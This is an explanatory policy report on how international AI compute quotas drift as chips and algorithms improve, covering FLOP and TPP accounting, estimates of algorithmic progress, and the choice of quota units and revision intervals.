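# How Often to Revise Compute Quotas as Chips and Algorithms Improve

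## Compute quotas and why their value changes

A compute quota is the amount of AI computing power that a state or firm may hold or use under an overall cap. In practice, "compute" means the specialized chips in data centers that train and run AI systems, and the hours those chips spend working. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) bases the case for rationing compute on the fact that chips are physical objects from a very concentrated supply chain, so inspectors can count them and governments can withhold them. The other two technical inputs to AI, data and algorithms, are harder to control because they are easy to copy and share.

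A fixed compute quota lets its holder do more every year, because chips get faster and training methods need less computation to reach the same result. Parties that agree on quotas therefore also have to agree on when and how to revise them.

No international compute quota is in force. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents (ABC News, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*). In November their presidents agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI, but neither side has explained how that will work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). Neither understanding limits how much compute anyone may have, and Campbell judged a sweeping agreement to slow AI unlikely (2026, *The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal*). Anyone drafting a revision clause must therefore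 rely on measured trends in chips and algorithms, published treaty proposals, national rules that already use compute as a legal measure, and the record of older limits on computers, warships and fishing fleets, which also kept improving with technology.

### Operations, speed and three kinds of limit

A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is a single step of arithmetic such as a multiplication. Total FLOP measures how much calculation a training run used. FLOP/s, or operations per second, measures how fast a chip or cluster works. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of Nvidia's A100 chip, which can perform 312 trillion operations a second. One A100 running at that speed for a week performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP.

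A quota can use either measure. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) distinguishes FLOP caps, which limit the total operations an actor may use in a period, from hardware caps, which limit the actor's computing capacity. Both cover all of an actor's computing. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) proposes a narrower FLOP cap, with tradable yearly allowances only for the FLOP that companies use to run models for consumers. It excludes training on the grounds that a blanket cap would harm research.

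Most existing law on compute uses thresholds rather than quotas. A compute threshold is a level above which a rule bans a training run, requires a report on it, or prompts an examination. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The US executive order of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, required reports on training runs above 10^26 FLOP. It also required owners to report clusters above a certain speed. That requirement was closer to a quota because it concerned possession, but it set no maximum. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would ban any training run above 10^24 FLOP.

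A threshold applies to each training run separately, regardless of how much compute the holder uses in total. A company that trains fifty models just under the threshold therefore complies with it. A company with fairly few chips can still cross the threshold with a long enough run. For example, a thousand Nvidia H100 chips working at 40% of their top speed pass 10^25 FLOP in a little under ten months.

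Limits on chip production restrict how many new chips factories make. They do not affect existing chips or, by themselves, determine who gets the new ones. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements, two of which include production caps. Plan A, a scenario by Larsen and colleagues (2026), combines a production cap with an allocation rule. As *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) describes it, countries would cap their total production of compute and sell permits to the highest bidder, and companies could then trade the permits freely. With tradable permits, the production cap starts to work like a set of quotas.

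Lowering a quota on holdings is more disruptive than lowering a threshold or a production cap, because it takes away capacity that the holder has already bought, housed and connected to the grid. A lower threshold changes which future runs the rule covers without requiring anyone to switch anything off, and a lower production cap affects chips that do not exist yet. The timing of revisions therefore matters more for quotas than for thresholds, which most of the literature discusses.

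### What a fixed quota is worth after two years

The value of a quota comes down to a product of five terms:

effective compute = number of chips × speed per chip × utilization × time × software efficiency

The first four terms give physical compute, in FLOP. The European Commission (2025) uses the same terms in the formula it offers companies for estimating their training compute under the AI Act, with an allowed error of 30%. Utilization is the share of a chip's theoretical top speed that it reaches in practice. Chips spend a lot of time waiting for data, and *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025) puts the usual range for training language models at 20 to 60%. The last term, software efficiency, is the number of base-year FLOP that one FLOP is worth with current methods, so it equals 1 in the base year.

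Take a holder whose quota is 10,000 H100s. Each chip has a top speed of about 990 trillion operations a second (990 TFLOP/s). Suppose the holder reaches 40% utilization and devotes all the chips to one training run of 90 days, or 7.776 million seconds, which is within the two to four months that Erben and colleagues give as typical. Then

10,000 × (990 × 10^12) × 0.40 × 7,776,000 ≈ 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP,

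about three times the EU threshold.

If the quota stays unchanged for two years, the holder still runs the same chips for the same 90 days, but trains with the methods available by then. If software efficiency triples each year, it reaches 3 × 3 = 9 times its starting level. If it grows tenfold each year, it reaches 100 times that level.

| | Software efficiency | Effective compute of the 90-day run (base-year FLOP) | H100s needed to match the original run |
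| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| When the parties set the quota | 1 | 3.1 × 10^25 | 10,000 |
| Two years later, tripling each year | 9 | 2.8 × 10^26 | about 1,100 |
| Two years later, tenfold each year | 100 | 3.1 × 10^27 | 100 |

Drift is the change in a quota's effective compute since the parties last set the quota. In this example it is ninefold or a hundredfold, even though an inspector would count 10,000 chips on both visits. Both growth rates match published estimates. Tripling is the estimate that *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) relies on, and tenfold is the median of the direct observations in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), though that paper calls direct observation quite unreliable.

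Faster chips add to drift only under some quotas. If the quota is a number of chips and the holder replaces its H100s with a model twice as fast, the ninefold gain becomes eighteenfold. If the quota is in FLOP/s, the holder may keep only half as many of the new chips, so it gains no compute, though it pays less for the same allowance. Heim and Koessler make the same point about thresholds: cheaper compute lets more actors afford a given capability but does not change how much compute it requires. Higher utilization has a similar but smaller effect. A holder that raises utilization from 20 to 60% triples its useful work without exceeding a hardware quota, whereas the increase would count against a quota on total FLOP used.

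*From AGI to ASI* (2026) splits the growth of effective compute into better hardware (1.5× a year), more investment in hardware (2.5×) and better algorithms (3×). Together these multiply to about 11× a year, which the paper rounds down to 10×. A fixed quota in FLOP/s stops the first two but does little to slow the third. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* found that even a cap of eight H100s would have ruled out only about half of the algorithmic innovations in a catalog of past ones.

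The identity simplifies by treating software efficiency as a single number. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that the gains depend heavily on scale. A widely used estimate puts a decade of progress at 22,000-fold, but the paper suggests it could be as little as 20-fold for runs of around 10^16 FLOP. Quotas would govern only far larger runs, but even there the same new method may help a large holder more than a small one, so a single multiplier will be somewhat wrong for most holders.

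A quota on total holdings also covers compute used to run models, where the training multiplier might not have applied. However, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) estimates the yearly software gain in running models at about 3.2×, with a wide margin of error, and finds it close to the rate for training.

### Which way to revise

If the parties want effective compute to grow by a factor *g* each year while software efficiency grows by a factor *s*, they have to multiply the physical quota by *g*/*s* each year. Holding capability constant (*g* = 1) therefore requires lowering the quota every year as software improves, but parties that want capability to grow may not need to lower it.

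Holding capability constant means *g* = 1. With software efficiency tripling, the quota must fall by two thirds every year. The Berkeley draft treaty pursues this aim through a threshold. Its limit of 10^24 FLOP is below the 3 × 10^24 that trained DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025, and was chosen partly as a buffer against algorithmic progress. The treaty would also restrict algorithmic research so that the buffer lasts. Barnett (2026) explains in *The Closing Window* that without such restrictions, governments must lower the threshold once developers can train a dangerous model below it. If progress continues for long enough, the whole approach fails, for example when a single consumer graphics card is sufficient to train such a model. A quota that shrinks by two thirds a year eventually fails for the same reason.

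Pacing growth is a different aim, in which the parties accept that AI will improve and try to agree on how fast. Sastry and colleagues list it among the things that control over compute could achieve. If the parties want effective compute to double each year while software efficiency triples, the physical quota must still fall by a third each year. If they allow effective compute to quadruple, the quota can rise by a third. Plan A lets physical compute grow. According to *Plan A by AI 2040*, a review of the plan, countries would limit their compute production to fourfold growth a year.

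Some quotas are meant mainly to preserve relative shares, so that no party gains on another. If every holder's software improves at the same rate, the ratios of effective compute stay the same, and the parties can scale all the quotas up or down together. If the rates differ, at least one quota has to change to preserve the shares. Suppose one state holds 60 units and another 40, a ratio of 1.5. Over two years, the first state's software efficiency rises ninefold and the second's fourfold, so the ratio of their effective compute rises to about 3.4. The parties can restore the original ratio by cutting the first state's quota to about 27 or raising the second's to 90. The first state will probably prefer the increase, and the second the cut.

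Heim and Koessler add some reasons to raise a limit that are unrelated to growth targets. Regulators may learn that models they worried about pose little risk, or society may get better at coping with them. In their view, the pace of algorithmic improvement is only an upper bound on how fast a threshold should fall. They also worry that a fixed threshold will capture more small firms as compute gets cheaper, which argues for raising it. The first two reasons apply to a quota on named holders, but the concern about small firms hardly does.

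A clause that requires revision without stating its purpose doesn't settle whether a threshold should rise or fall. Article 51(3) of the AI Act requires the European Commission to amend its thresholds "in light of evolving technological developments, such as algorithmic improvements or increased hardware efficiency", so that they reflect the state of the art. Algorithmic improvements are a reason to lower a threshold if the goal is a constant level of capability, but a reason to raise it if the goal is to track the most advanced models. This ambiguity is tolerable in a domestic reporting rule, but in a treaty it would let each party argue at every review for whichever direction suited it.

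### Stability against accuracy

Whatever the quota's purpose, long gaps between reviews let holders plan, but short gaps keep the quota's meaning close to what the parties agreed.

Ignoring the planning side is expensive. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a US think tank, estimates that opening a year late costs an illustrative 100-megawatt data center in the United States more than $500 million over its life, or over 5% of its total value. A quota cut that idles a finished data center does at least comparable damage for each year the cut lasts. Even in the milder case of the worked example, a party holding capability constant would have to switch off almost 8,900 of its 10,000 chips at the two-year review. Investors who expect such a cut will build less or press their government to refuse it.

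Drift compounds, however, the longer a quota goes unrevised. If growth is threefold a year, the quota is off by a factor of 1.7 after six months, 3 after one year and 9 after two. If growth is tenfold, the factors are 3.2, 10 and 100. Heim and Koessler would have regulators check thresholds at least every couple of months. Revising quotas that often would limit drift to a factor of about 1.2 with threefold growth and 1.5 with tenfold growth. But Heim and Koessler were writing about a domestic regulator adjusting a filter. Rival states that renegotiated their holdings six times a year would be negotiating almost constantly, and the agreement could collapse in any round.

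How much drift the parties can tolerate depends on what the quota is for. If it is meant to preserve shares, a late revision is unfair to someone for a while, but the next review can correct it. If it is meant to limit capability and drift lets a holder train a model that the quota was supposed to prevent, cutting the quota afterwards does not remove the model. Barnett points out that a model which took 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train can run on a cluster of only a few, and that other states may have no way to verify that its owner has deleted every copy.

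## Measuring how fast chips and algorithms improve

Outsiders can estimate hardware progress within fairly narrow margins because chips have specification sheets and prices. Algorithms have neither, and published estimates of how fast they improve range from about 2× to 60× a year. A review body's choice among these estimates will change the quota far more than any remaining uncertainty about chips.

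### Better chips and more chips

The speed of AI chips on 16-bit numbers, a common format in AI work, has grown 36% a year, doubling every 2.3 years (Rahman, *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*). *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) gives a faster rate, 1.6× a year, for the chips in the leading AI supercomputers. Number formats may explain part of the gap, since Rahman holds the format fixed and notes that better formats and specialized circuits brought further gains.

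Faster chips also cost more, so performance per dollar improves at a different rate from performance per chip. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, divides the combined performance of all AI chips sold in a quarter by what buyers spent on them. It measures performance as total processing performance (TPP), which US export rules define as a chip's operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it processes. From 2023 to the end of 2025, an inflation-adjusted dollar bought about 49% more performance each year (90% confidence interval: 36% to 66%).

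The yearly rate has varied widely around that average. Performance per dollar grew 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. A review body that looked only at the previous twelve months could find almost no hardware progress at one review and a doubling at the next, even though the long-run trend had not changed. It would do better to average over at least two chip generations.

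Performance per watt has improved a little more slowly, by 40% a year for leading ML hardware (Epoch AI, *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year*, 2024) and 34% a year for leading supercomputers (*Trends in AI Supercomputers*).

Sales figures instead measure the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter. Juniewicz and You (2026) found in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that this total has grown about 2.5× a year since 2024, down from about 6× in 2023. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull between chip generations. Nvidia had not yet recorded any sales of its next generation, Rubin, in the quarter that ended in July 2026.

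The 2.5× figure mixes better chips with more chips. In the leading supercomputers, the number of chips and the speed of each chip both grew 1.6× a year, which multiplies to about 2.6×. Broadcom's shipments of TPUs, the custom chips it produces for Google, show the same mixture. In one quarter of 2026, it shipped about 65% more units than in the quarter before, but the computing power of those shipments doubled because newer models made up more of the total, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*.

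Chips can keep improving under a quota that stops its holder from adding more of them. Drafters who used 2.5× as the rate of hardware progress would therefore cut quotas to offset growth that the quotas already prevent. They would make the same mistake if they used the growth in training compute for frontier language models, because much of it comes from using more chips and training for longer. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* puts that growth at 5× a year since 2020.

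Operations per second don't capture all of the improvement, however. AI agents, models that work through long tasks on their own, need fast memory and fast links between chips as well as fast arithmetic. *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Li, 2026) uses an Epoch index of chip performance that includes all three. It finds that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6× in a year, while its capacity in 8-bit operations grew 2.6×. A holder whose chips matched the world average could have run about 1.8 times as many agents under a fixed FLOP/s quota, even without better software. The earlier claim that faster chips add nothing to a quota in FLOP/s is therefore only approximately true, and it is least accurate for holders that mostly run agents.

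### Two ways to estimate algorithmic progress

Algorithmic progress is the yearly fall in the training compute needed to reach a given capability, including gains from better data. Researchers infer it from models that companies have released, using an estimate of each model's training compute, a capability score and a release date. Anson Ho of Epoch AI reviews the estimates of algorithmic progress in *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) and finds that they rely on two methods.

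One method is to fit a line to the most efficient models at each capability level. The researcher picks a level, such as a certain benchmark score, and finds each model that reached it with less training compute than any earlier model. The slope of a line through those models gives the rate of progress. If the least compute used to reach the score fell from 10^25 FLOP to 10^24 FLOP in a year, progress at that level was tenfold. The slope differs between levels, so the researcher has to combine the slopes into one number.

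The other method fits a statistical model to all the data at once. In its simplest form, the model is

capability = *a* + *b* × log₁₀(training compute) + *c* × years

Here *b* is the number of points that ten times more compute adds to the score, and *c* is the number of points that a year of better software adds when compute stays the same. After a year, developers can match the old score with 10^(*c*/*b*) times less compute. If *b* is 10 points, a year of better software that adds 5 points reduces the compute needed by a factor of 10^0.5, or about 3.2, and one that adds 10 points reduces it by a factor of 10. Because *c*/*b* is an exponent, a moderate error in either coefficient greatly changes the result.

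Line fitting assumes less about how compute and capability relate, but each line is based on only a few models. The statistical method uses more of the data, but the accuracy of its estimate depends on how accurate its equation is.

### The main estimates

For years the standard figure was about 3× a year, from a 2024 paper by Ho and colleagues. They relied mainly on a statistical model of data from 2012 to 2023 and looked only at pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text. Their figure is best treated as historical because it leaves out post-training, the later stage in which developers refine the model with examples, feedback and practice problems. The data also end before September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which rely heavily on post-training.

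MIRI, the institute that drafted the treaty with the 10^24 FLOP limit, published a much higher estimate. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) fits trend lines to models from 2023 to 2025, using training compute from Epoch and capability scores from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. A weighted average of the slopes gives about 60× a year, which means the compute needed for a given capability halves every two months. The weights were subjective, and the median slope is only 16× a year. After considering other evidence, Aaron Scher, who wrote the post, expected about 20× over the following year, with an 80% interval of 2× to 200×.

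In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) also arrived at 3×, but they studied what it costs to run a model, not what it takes to train one. For each of three benchmarks, they multiplied the number of tokens (chunks of text) a model read and wrote by the price per token, then estimated how fast the cost of a given score fell between April 2024 and late 2025. Among the models with the best combinations of price and score, that cost fell 5× to 10× a year.

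Part of that fall came from cheaper hardware and from competition between sellers. To remove the effect of competition, they repeated the calculation with open-weight models, which anyone can host and which should therefore sell for close to what they cost to run. They then divided by the decline in hardware prices, which left about 3× a year. This figure is relevant to a quota that covers running models, but it doesn't confirm the 3× figure for training. The rate also varied with quality. On a benchmark of difficult science questions, the cost of reaching the highest scores fell 31× a year, while the cost of reaching the lowest fell only 1.7×.

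Ho's 2026 review covers training compute, including post-training. Ho's best guess is 10× a year, with an 80% interval of 2× to 50×. Ho based this judgment on existing estimates rather than a new measurement, and says it might change from day to day. Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, a running list of the group's work through September 2026, contains no later estimate of the rate.

| Estimate | What it covers | Method | Rate per year (interval) |
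| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | Pre-training | Mainly a statistical model | 3× (95%: 1.5× to 64×, with updated data) |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) | Mostly pre-training | Statistical model | 3× (95%: 2× to 40×) |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) | Mostly pre-training | Statistical model | 6× (95%: 2× to 50×); 20× with a different fit |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) | Mostly pre-training | Fitted lines | 10× (estimates from 2× to 400×) |
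| MIRI | Mostly pre-training | Fitted lines | 16× (median) or 60× (weighted mean) |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Running models | Regression on prices | 3× |
| Ho | All training | Judgment from the literature | 10× (80%: 2× to 50×) |

### Why the estimates disagree

The biggest problem is a shortage of good data. Companies often don't disclose how much compute they used, so researchers have to estimate it. Benchmarks also go out of date quickly, because once most models score near the maximum, the scores no longer separate them. This leaves few models for fitting each trend line, and a single pair can produce an absurd slope. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the training compute. If that fivefold gain recurred every month, the compute needed for the same performance would fall by a factor of 5^12, or about 244 million, in a year.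 Ho discards results like this as outliers, but the shortage of data also affects the slopes that look reasonable.

Researchers can get different results from the same slopes, depending on how they combine them. MIRI's figures of 16× and 60× differ almost fourfold only because one is a median and the other a weighted mean.

Benchmark scores can overstate progress because developers tune models to do well on the tests. Ho thinks this justifies lowering the estimates only slightly, since at least some of the gains carry over to other tasks.

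Missing post-training data could bias the estimates in either direction. A study that leaves out post-training misses gains such as those from the first reasoning models, which Ho and Berg put at roughly 10× on some benchmarks. But that gain came in one step. Spread over two years, it multiplies the yearly rate by about 3.2, and nobody knows whether another step of that size will follow. A study that uses the scores of post-trained models but counts only their pre-training compute overstates software progress, because some of the gains came from compute it didn't count.

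Distillation, or training a small model on the outputs of a larger one, creates a similar accounting problem. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities with 3% of its training compute. Researchers usually count only the small model's compute, so distillation looks like a gain of thirty to forty times even though the large model had to be trained first.

MIRI's figure measures catch-up progress, or how quickly later developers can match a capability that already exists. Distillation helps them catch up, but as Ho points out, it doesn't let anyone go beyond the best existing model with the same compute. A small quota holder can gain a lot from distillation if a larger model is available to copy. The largest holders under a cap have no bigger model to learn from, so catch-up estimates probably overstate how quickly the frontier would advance under a quota.

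Statistical models can also go wrong when laboratories differ in the quality of their software. One of Ho's papers assumed that every laboratory has equally good software at any given date, which Ho now calls clearly false. The researcher Parker Whitfill objected that this assumption can bias the result in either direction, and that true progress could be as much as nine times slower than the paper estimated. If the laboratories with the largest training runs also have the best methods, some of their software advantage shows up in the model as an effect of compute, so *b* comes out too high and the estimated rate of progress too low. If a laboratory with unusually good methods releases its first models late in the period, using small runs, its advantage shows up as progress across the whole field, and the estimated rate comes out too high. A treaty body would face the same difficulty with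 states whose software differs.

These flaws are serious, but they don't all bias the estimates in the same direction. Ho still believes that algorithms improve severalfold each year, partly because different methods agree on that rough rate. A simple comparison also supports it. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b used about the same training compute as GPT-3 but did far better on a broad test of knowledge, which implies algorithmic progress of 2× to 5× a year.

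### Gains that grow with the size of the training run

All these estimates treat algorithmic progress as a single multiplier, but *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* gives reason to doubt this, because it reports gains that depend on the scale of compute. Its experiments compare the Transformer, the design behind current language models, with the LSTM, an older design. The Transformer needed 6.3 times less compute for the same result at 10^15 FLOP, and 26 times less at 3 × 10^16 FLOP.

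If this pattern continued up to 10^23 FLOP, the total gain would exceed 20,000-fold. Most of it comes from the switch to the Transformer and a better balance between a model's size and the amount of data it trains on. The other innovations the paper examined added little. In this account, much of the measured progress came from applying a few old ideas at ever larger scales.

The experiments ran from 10^13 to 10^18 FLOP, and the LSTM runs stayed below 10^17, so the estimate for 10^23 FLOP extends the trend by at least five orders of magnitude. The pattern might not hold that far. The paper also leaves out post-training and takes its figure for data improvements from other studies. Its estimate is 2.23× per year, well below Ho's best guess.

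If gains depend on scale, a binding quota would slow the progress that the parties revise it for. The two measurements above give a rough estimate of how much. The Transformer's advantage grew about fourfold while compute grew thirtyfold, so the advantage rises roughly with compute to the power of 0.42. Frontier training compute has grown 5× a year, and 5^0.42 is about 2, so larger training runs alone would have doubled the measured efficiency gain each year, without any new ideas. A quota that kept the largest runs at a fixed size would remove that factor of 2, so progress of 10× a year would drop to 5×, and 3× to 1.5×. These numbers are only illustrative, because they come from tiny experiments on one past design change.

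A quota could also slow the search for new methods. Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, has said that many ideas that look good at small scale fail at large scale, so developers need large experiments to find out which work. Some methods may not be worth trying on small models. Ho suggests that reasoning training would have been wasted on a model like GPT-2. But the catalog of past innovations described earlier suggests that plenty of research would still be possible under a quota.

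A review body that ignored this effect would cut quotas too deeply. Suppose the parties want to hold capability constant, and the body cuts the quota to a tenth each year because it assumes software still improves 10× a year. If software improves only 5× a year under the cap, effective compute halves in the first year and falls to a quarter of its starting level after two.

### The case that better data explains most of the gains

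A compute quota would have much less influence over progress if most software gains came from better data, as the researcher Beren Millidge argues. Developers used to train models on largely unfiltered web text. They now filter it heavily, add text written by other models, and tailor the mixture to the tasks they care about. They also spend billions of dollars on data, including simulated environments in which models practice tasks.

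One piece of evidence for this view is Ho's observation that models improved over the year before the review even though training compute grew little. This is hard to explain if the gains come mainly from larger runs. Data can also explain improvements that seem too large for the visible changes in design. At 10× a year, efficiency would have risen a millionfold in the nearly six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, yet the two models have broadly similar designs.

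If Millidge is right, progress would continue under a quota at close to its old rate, because a holder can improve its data without making its training runs larger. The quota would still have some effect, because models need compute to write synthetic data, and a quota on total holdings covers that compute too. Better data might also help large runs more than small ones, in which case a quota would limit the gains from better data.

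Data probably doesn't explain all of the measured progress. Some studies tried to exclude distilled models and synthetic data and still found very fast progress. Ho concludes that data and scale both matter but don't fully account for it. A review body should therefore expect a quota to slow algorithmic progress somewhat, but should wait to lower its planning rate until measurements under the quota show a slowdown.

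### The range to plan for

A sensible central assumption is 10× a year, and a revision clause should still work if the true rate is anywhere from 2× to 50×. The older figure of 3× is too low as a central assumption because its data stop in 2023 and leave out post-training. MIRI's 60× is too high because it depends on subjective weights, and its author expected 20×.

Evidence since Ho's review gives some reason to think 10× might be low. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, the best models have gained 14 points a year since reasoning models arrived, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. In November 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored above even the faster trend, though Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, stress that this is a single data point. Some of the acceleration could come from more compute,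 so it doesn't translate directly into a rate of algorithmic progress. AI systems that help with research could raise that rate further.

Parties that want to hold capability constant would have to halve the quota each year if algorithms become 2× as efficient annually, cut it to a tenth at 10×, and cut it to a fiftieth at 50×. If the quota counts chips, they would also have to allow for chips getting 1.36 to 1.6 times faster each year. That raises the combined annual improvement from 10× to between 14× and 16× in the central case, and widens the full range from 2×–50× to roughly 3×–80×.

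The parties could narrow this range themselves. Much of the uncertainty exists because outside researchers don't know how much compute companies use, especially in post-training. An agreement could require quota holders to report this confidentially to the review body. The body could also commission the experiments Ho recommends, which would compare old and new methods at much larger scales than academic researchers can afford. Until it has such results, 2× to 50× is the range to plan for in a quota counted in FLOP or FLOP/s.

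## Choosing the unit the quota is counted in

Better software raises the value of a quota at the same rate whether the parties count chips, operations, watts or dollars. The choice of unit determines how much hardware progress adds to that growth and what inspectors must check. The table compares five units. Its last column multiplies the yearly hardware gain by the central assumption of 10× a year for software.

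| Unit | What inspectors can verify | What it misses | What raises its value, besides software | Yearly drift: hardware alone | Yearly drift: with software |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Number of chips | Physical counts and serial numbers | Differences in speed between chips | Faster chips | 1.36× to 1.6× | 14× to 16× |
| FLOP/s (H100-equivalents or TPP) | Chip counts and tested specifications | Memory, networking and utilization | Faster memory and links, shorter number formats | About 1× for arithmetic | About 10× |
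| Total training FLOP | Usage logs, checked against a second estimate | Compute for running models | Shifting work from training to running models | About 1× | About 10× |
| Electrical power | Meters and grid connections | What the electricity is for | More computation per watt | 1.34× to 1.4× | 13× to 14× |
| Spending | Audited accounts | In-house chips, subsidies, local price differences | Falling prices | About 1.5× | About 15× |

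Software accounts for most of the drift in every row. The choice of unit changes the yearly rate by a factor of at most 1.6, while estimates for software range from 2× to 50×. Ease of verification should therefore matter more than hardware drift when choosing the unit. But hardware improvements arrive in jumps, so a holder that replaces all its chips under a chip quota gains several years of progress at once.

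### Counting chips

A chip count is the easiest limit to explain and inspect. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would already require each party to keep a register of the type, quantity and serial numbers of the chips in its larger clusters, and update it at least every 90 days.

It is difficult to define what counts as one chip. Rubin, Nvidia's newest generation, has two large processor dies in a package that Nvidia sells as one GPU. Nvidia's specification sheet lists 12 chips in that package, including memory. If a quota counted packages, manufacturers would have a reason to put more silicon in each one.

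Governments have dealt with differences between chips by adding the word "equivalent". The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) described a cap on exports as the equivalent of 50,000 advanced GPUs per country. Tom's Hardware's *New Commerce Department AI export rules could be seismic change for CSPs* describes a later US proposal to simplify exports of up to 1,000 Nvidia GB300 chips "or equivalent hardware". Deciding how many older chips equal one GB300 requires a measure of speed.

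### TPP and the H100-equivalent

Total processing performance supplies that measure. The calculation has three steps:

1. Find how many trillion multiply-accumulate operations the chip can perform each second. In one such operation, the chip multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total. The rules call this figure MacTOPS.
2. Double it, because each operation contains a multiplication and an addition.
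3. Multiply by the length in bits of the numbers that the chip multiplies.

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

The MIRI draft defines one H100-equivalent as 990 TFLOP/s in 16-bit format, or 15,840 TPP. An H100 performs 495 trillion 16-bit multiply-accumulate operations a second. Each counts as two operations, which gives 990 TFLOP/s, and multiplying by the bit length of 16 gives the TPP. The draft also lists the combined speed of 16 H100s as 15,840 TFLOP/s, which is easy to confuse with the TPP of a single H100.

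The formula uses non-sparse speeds. Some chips can run faster by skipping part of the work when enough of the numbers are zero, and manufacturers often advertise this higher speed. Nvidia lists Rubin at 50,000 TFLOP/s on 4-bit numbers with this shortcut and 35,000 without it, so using the higher speed would give a TPP of 200,000 instead of 140,000.

A US export rule of January 2025 set a quota of 790 million TPP for many countries. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* equates this with roughly 50,000 high-end GPUs. At 15,840 TPP per H100, the quota comes to 49,874 H100s. The equivalent number of Rubin GPUs depends on how the parties count speed.

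| How the parties count speed | One H100 | One Rubin | H100s per Rubin | Rubins within the quota |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TFLOP/s in 16-bit format | 990 | 4,000 | 4.0 | About 12,300 |
| Highest TPP in any format | 15,840 | 140,000 | 8.8 | About 5,640 |
| TFLOP/s in the fastest format | 1,980 (8-bit) | 35,000 (4-bit) | 17.7 | About 2,820 |

The two parts of MIRI's definition give the same count for the H100 but not for Rubin, which is 4.0 H100-equivalents by its 16-bit speed and 8.8 by its TPP. A holder with Rubins would insist on the 16-bit reading, which allows it more than twice as many chips. US export rules avoid this dispute by using the highest TPP a chip reaches in any format, and a treaty should do the same. The whole quota would then allow Rubins drawing about 14 megawatts, since Nvidia fits 40,000 of them into a 100-megawatt data center.

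### How number formats distort the count

AI chips can work with numbers of different lengths, and they process shorter, less precise numbers faster. Erben and colleagues note that halving the length typically doubles the operations per second on the same hardware. A quota of 10 million TFLOP/s that doesn't state the number format could therefore mean about 10,000 H100s working in 16-bit format or about 5,000 working in 8-bit.

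Chipmakers now work mostly on speeding up the short number formats. According to SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip industry, Rubin is about 3.5 times as fast as the previous generation's GB200 in 4-bit and 8-bit formats but only 1.6 times as fast in 16-bit. A review body that tracked only 16-bit speed would miss more than half of the gain in the shorter formats.

TPP corrects for format by giving an 8-bit operation half the weight of a 16-bit one, which is probably too little. Erben and colleagues report that a model trained in 32-bit format performs only marginally better than one trained with the same number of 16-bit operations. If roughly the same is true between 16 and 8 bits, a holder that switches its training to 8-bit nearly doubles its useful compute without changing its TPP. This drift will end, because going from 16 bits to 4 takes only two halvings and leaves little room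 for more.

The MIRI draft uses a different convention for the total FLOP of a training run. The developer counts the operations in the format it used, converts them to 16-bit equivalents, and reports whichever number is higher. If the parties convert by bit length, a run of 10^24 8-bit operations converts to 5 × 10^23 but still counts as 10^24, while a run of 10^24 32-bit operations counts as 2 × 10^24. Using a format shorter than 16 bits therefore doesn't lower the count, which fits the evidence better than TPP does. The rule overcounts 32-bit training, but large developers have little reason to train that way.

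An agreement that limits both capacity and training has to use consistent conventions for counting them. The draft would leave groups of up to 16 H100s unmonitored. By its calculation, 16 H100s at 50% utilization would need about a week in 8-bit format to reach 10^22 FLOP, the threshold at which training runs require monitoring. In 16-bit format, the same chips would take two weeks.

Some methods barely use floating-point arithmetic. BitNet, an experimental design, replaces most multiplications with additions and uses very short numbers. Erben and colleagues suggest that the usual formula for counting operations might overstate the compute of such a model by a factor of about 38. They derive that factor from energy use, so it is only a rough guide to the number of operations. But a quota that counted only floating-point operations might count almost none of the model's compute, so the definition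 should specify how to count integer and binary operations.

### Memory and networking

TPP doesn't measure how quickly data reaches the processor. IAPS's *New BIS Licensing Policy for H200s* explains that faster memory lets developers train larger models, keep chips busier and use mixture-of-experts designs, which activate only part of a model for each token.

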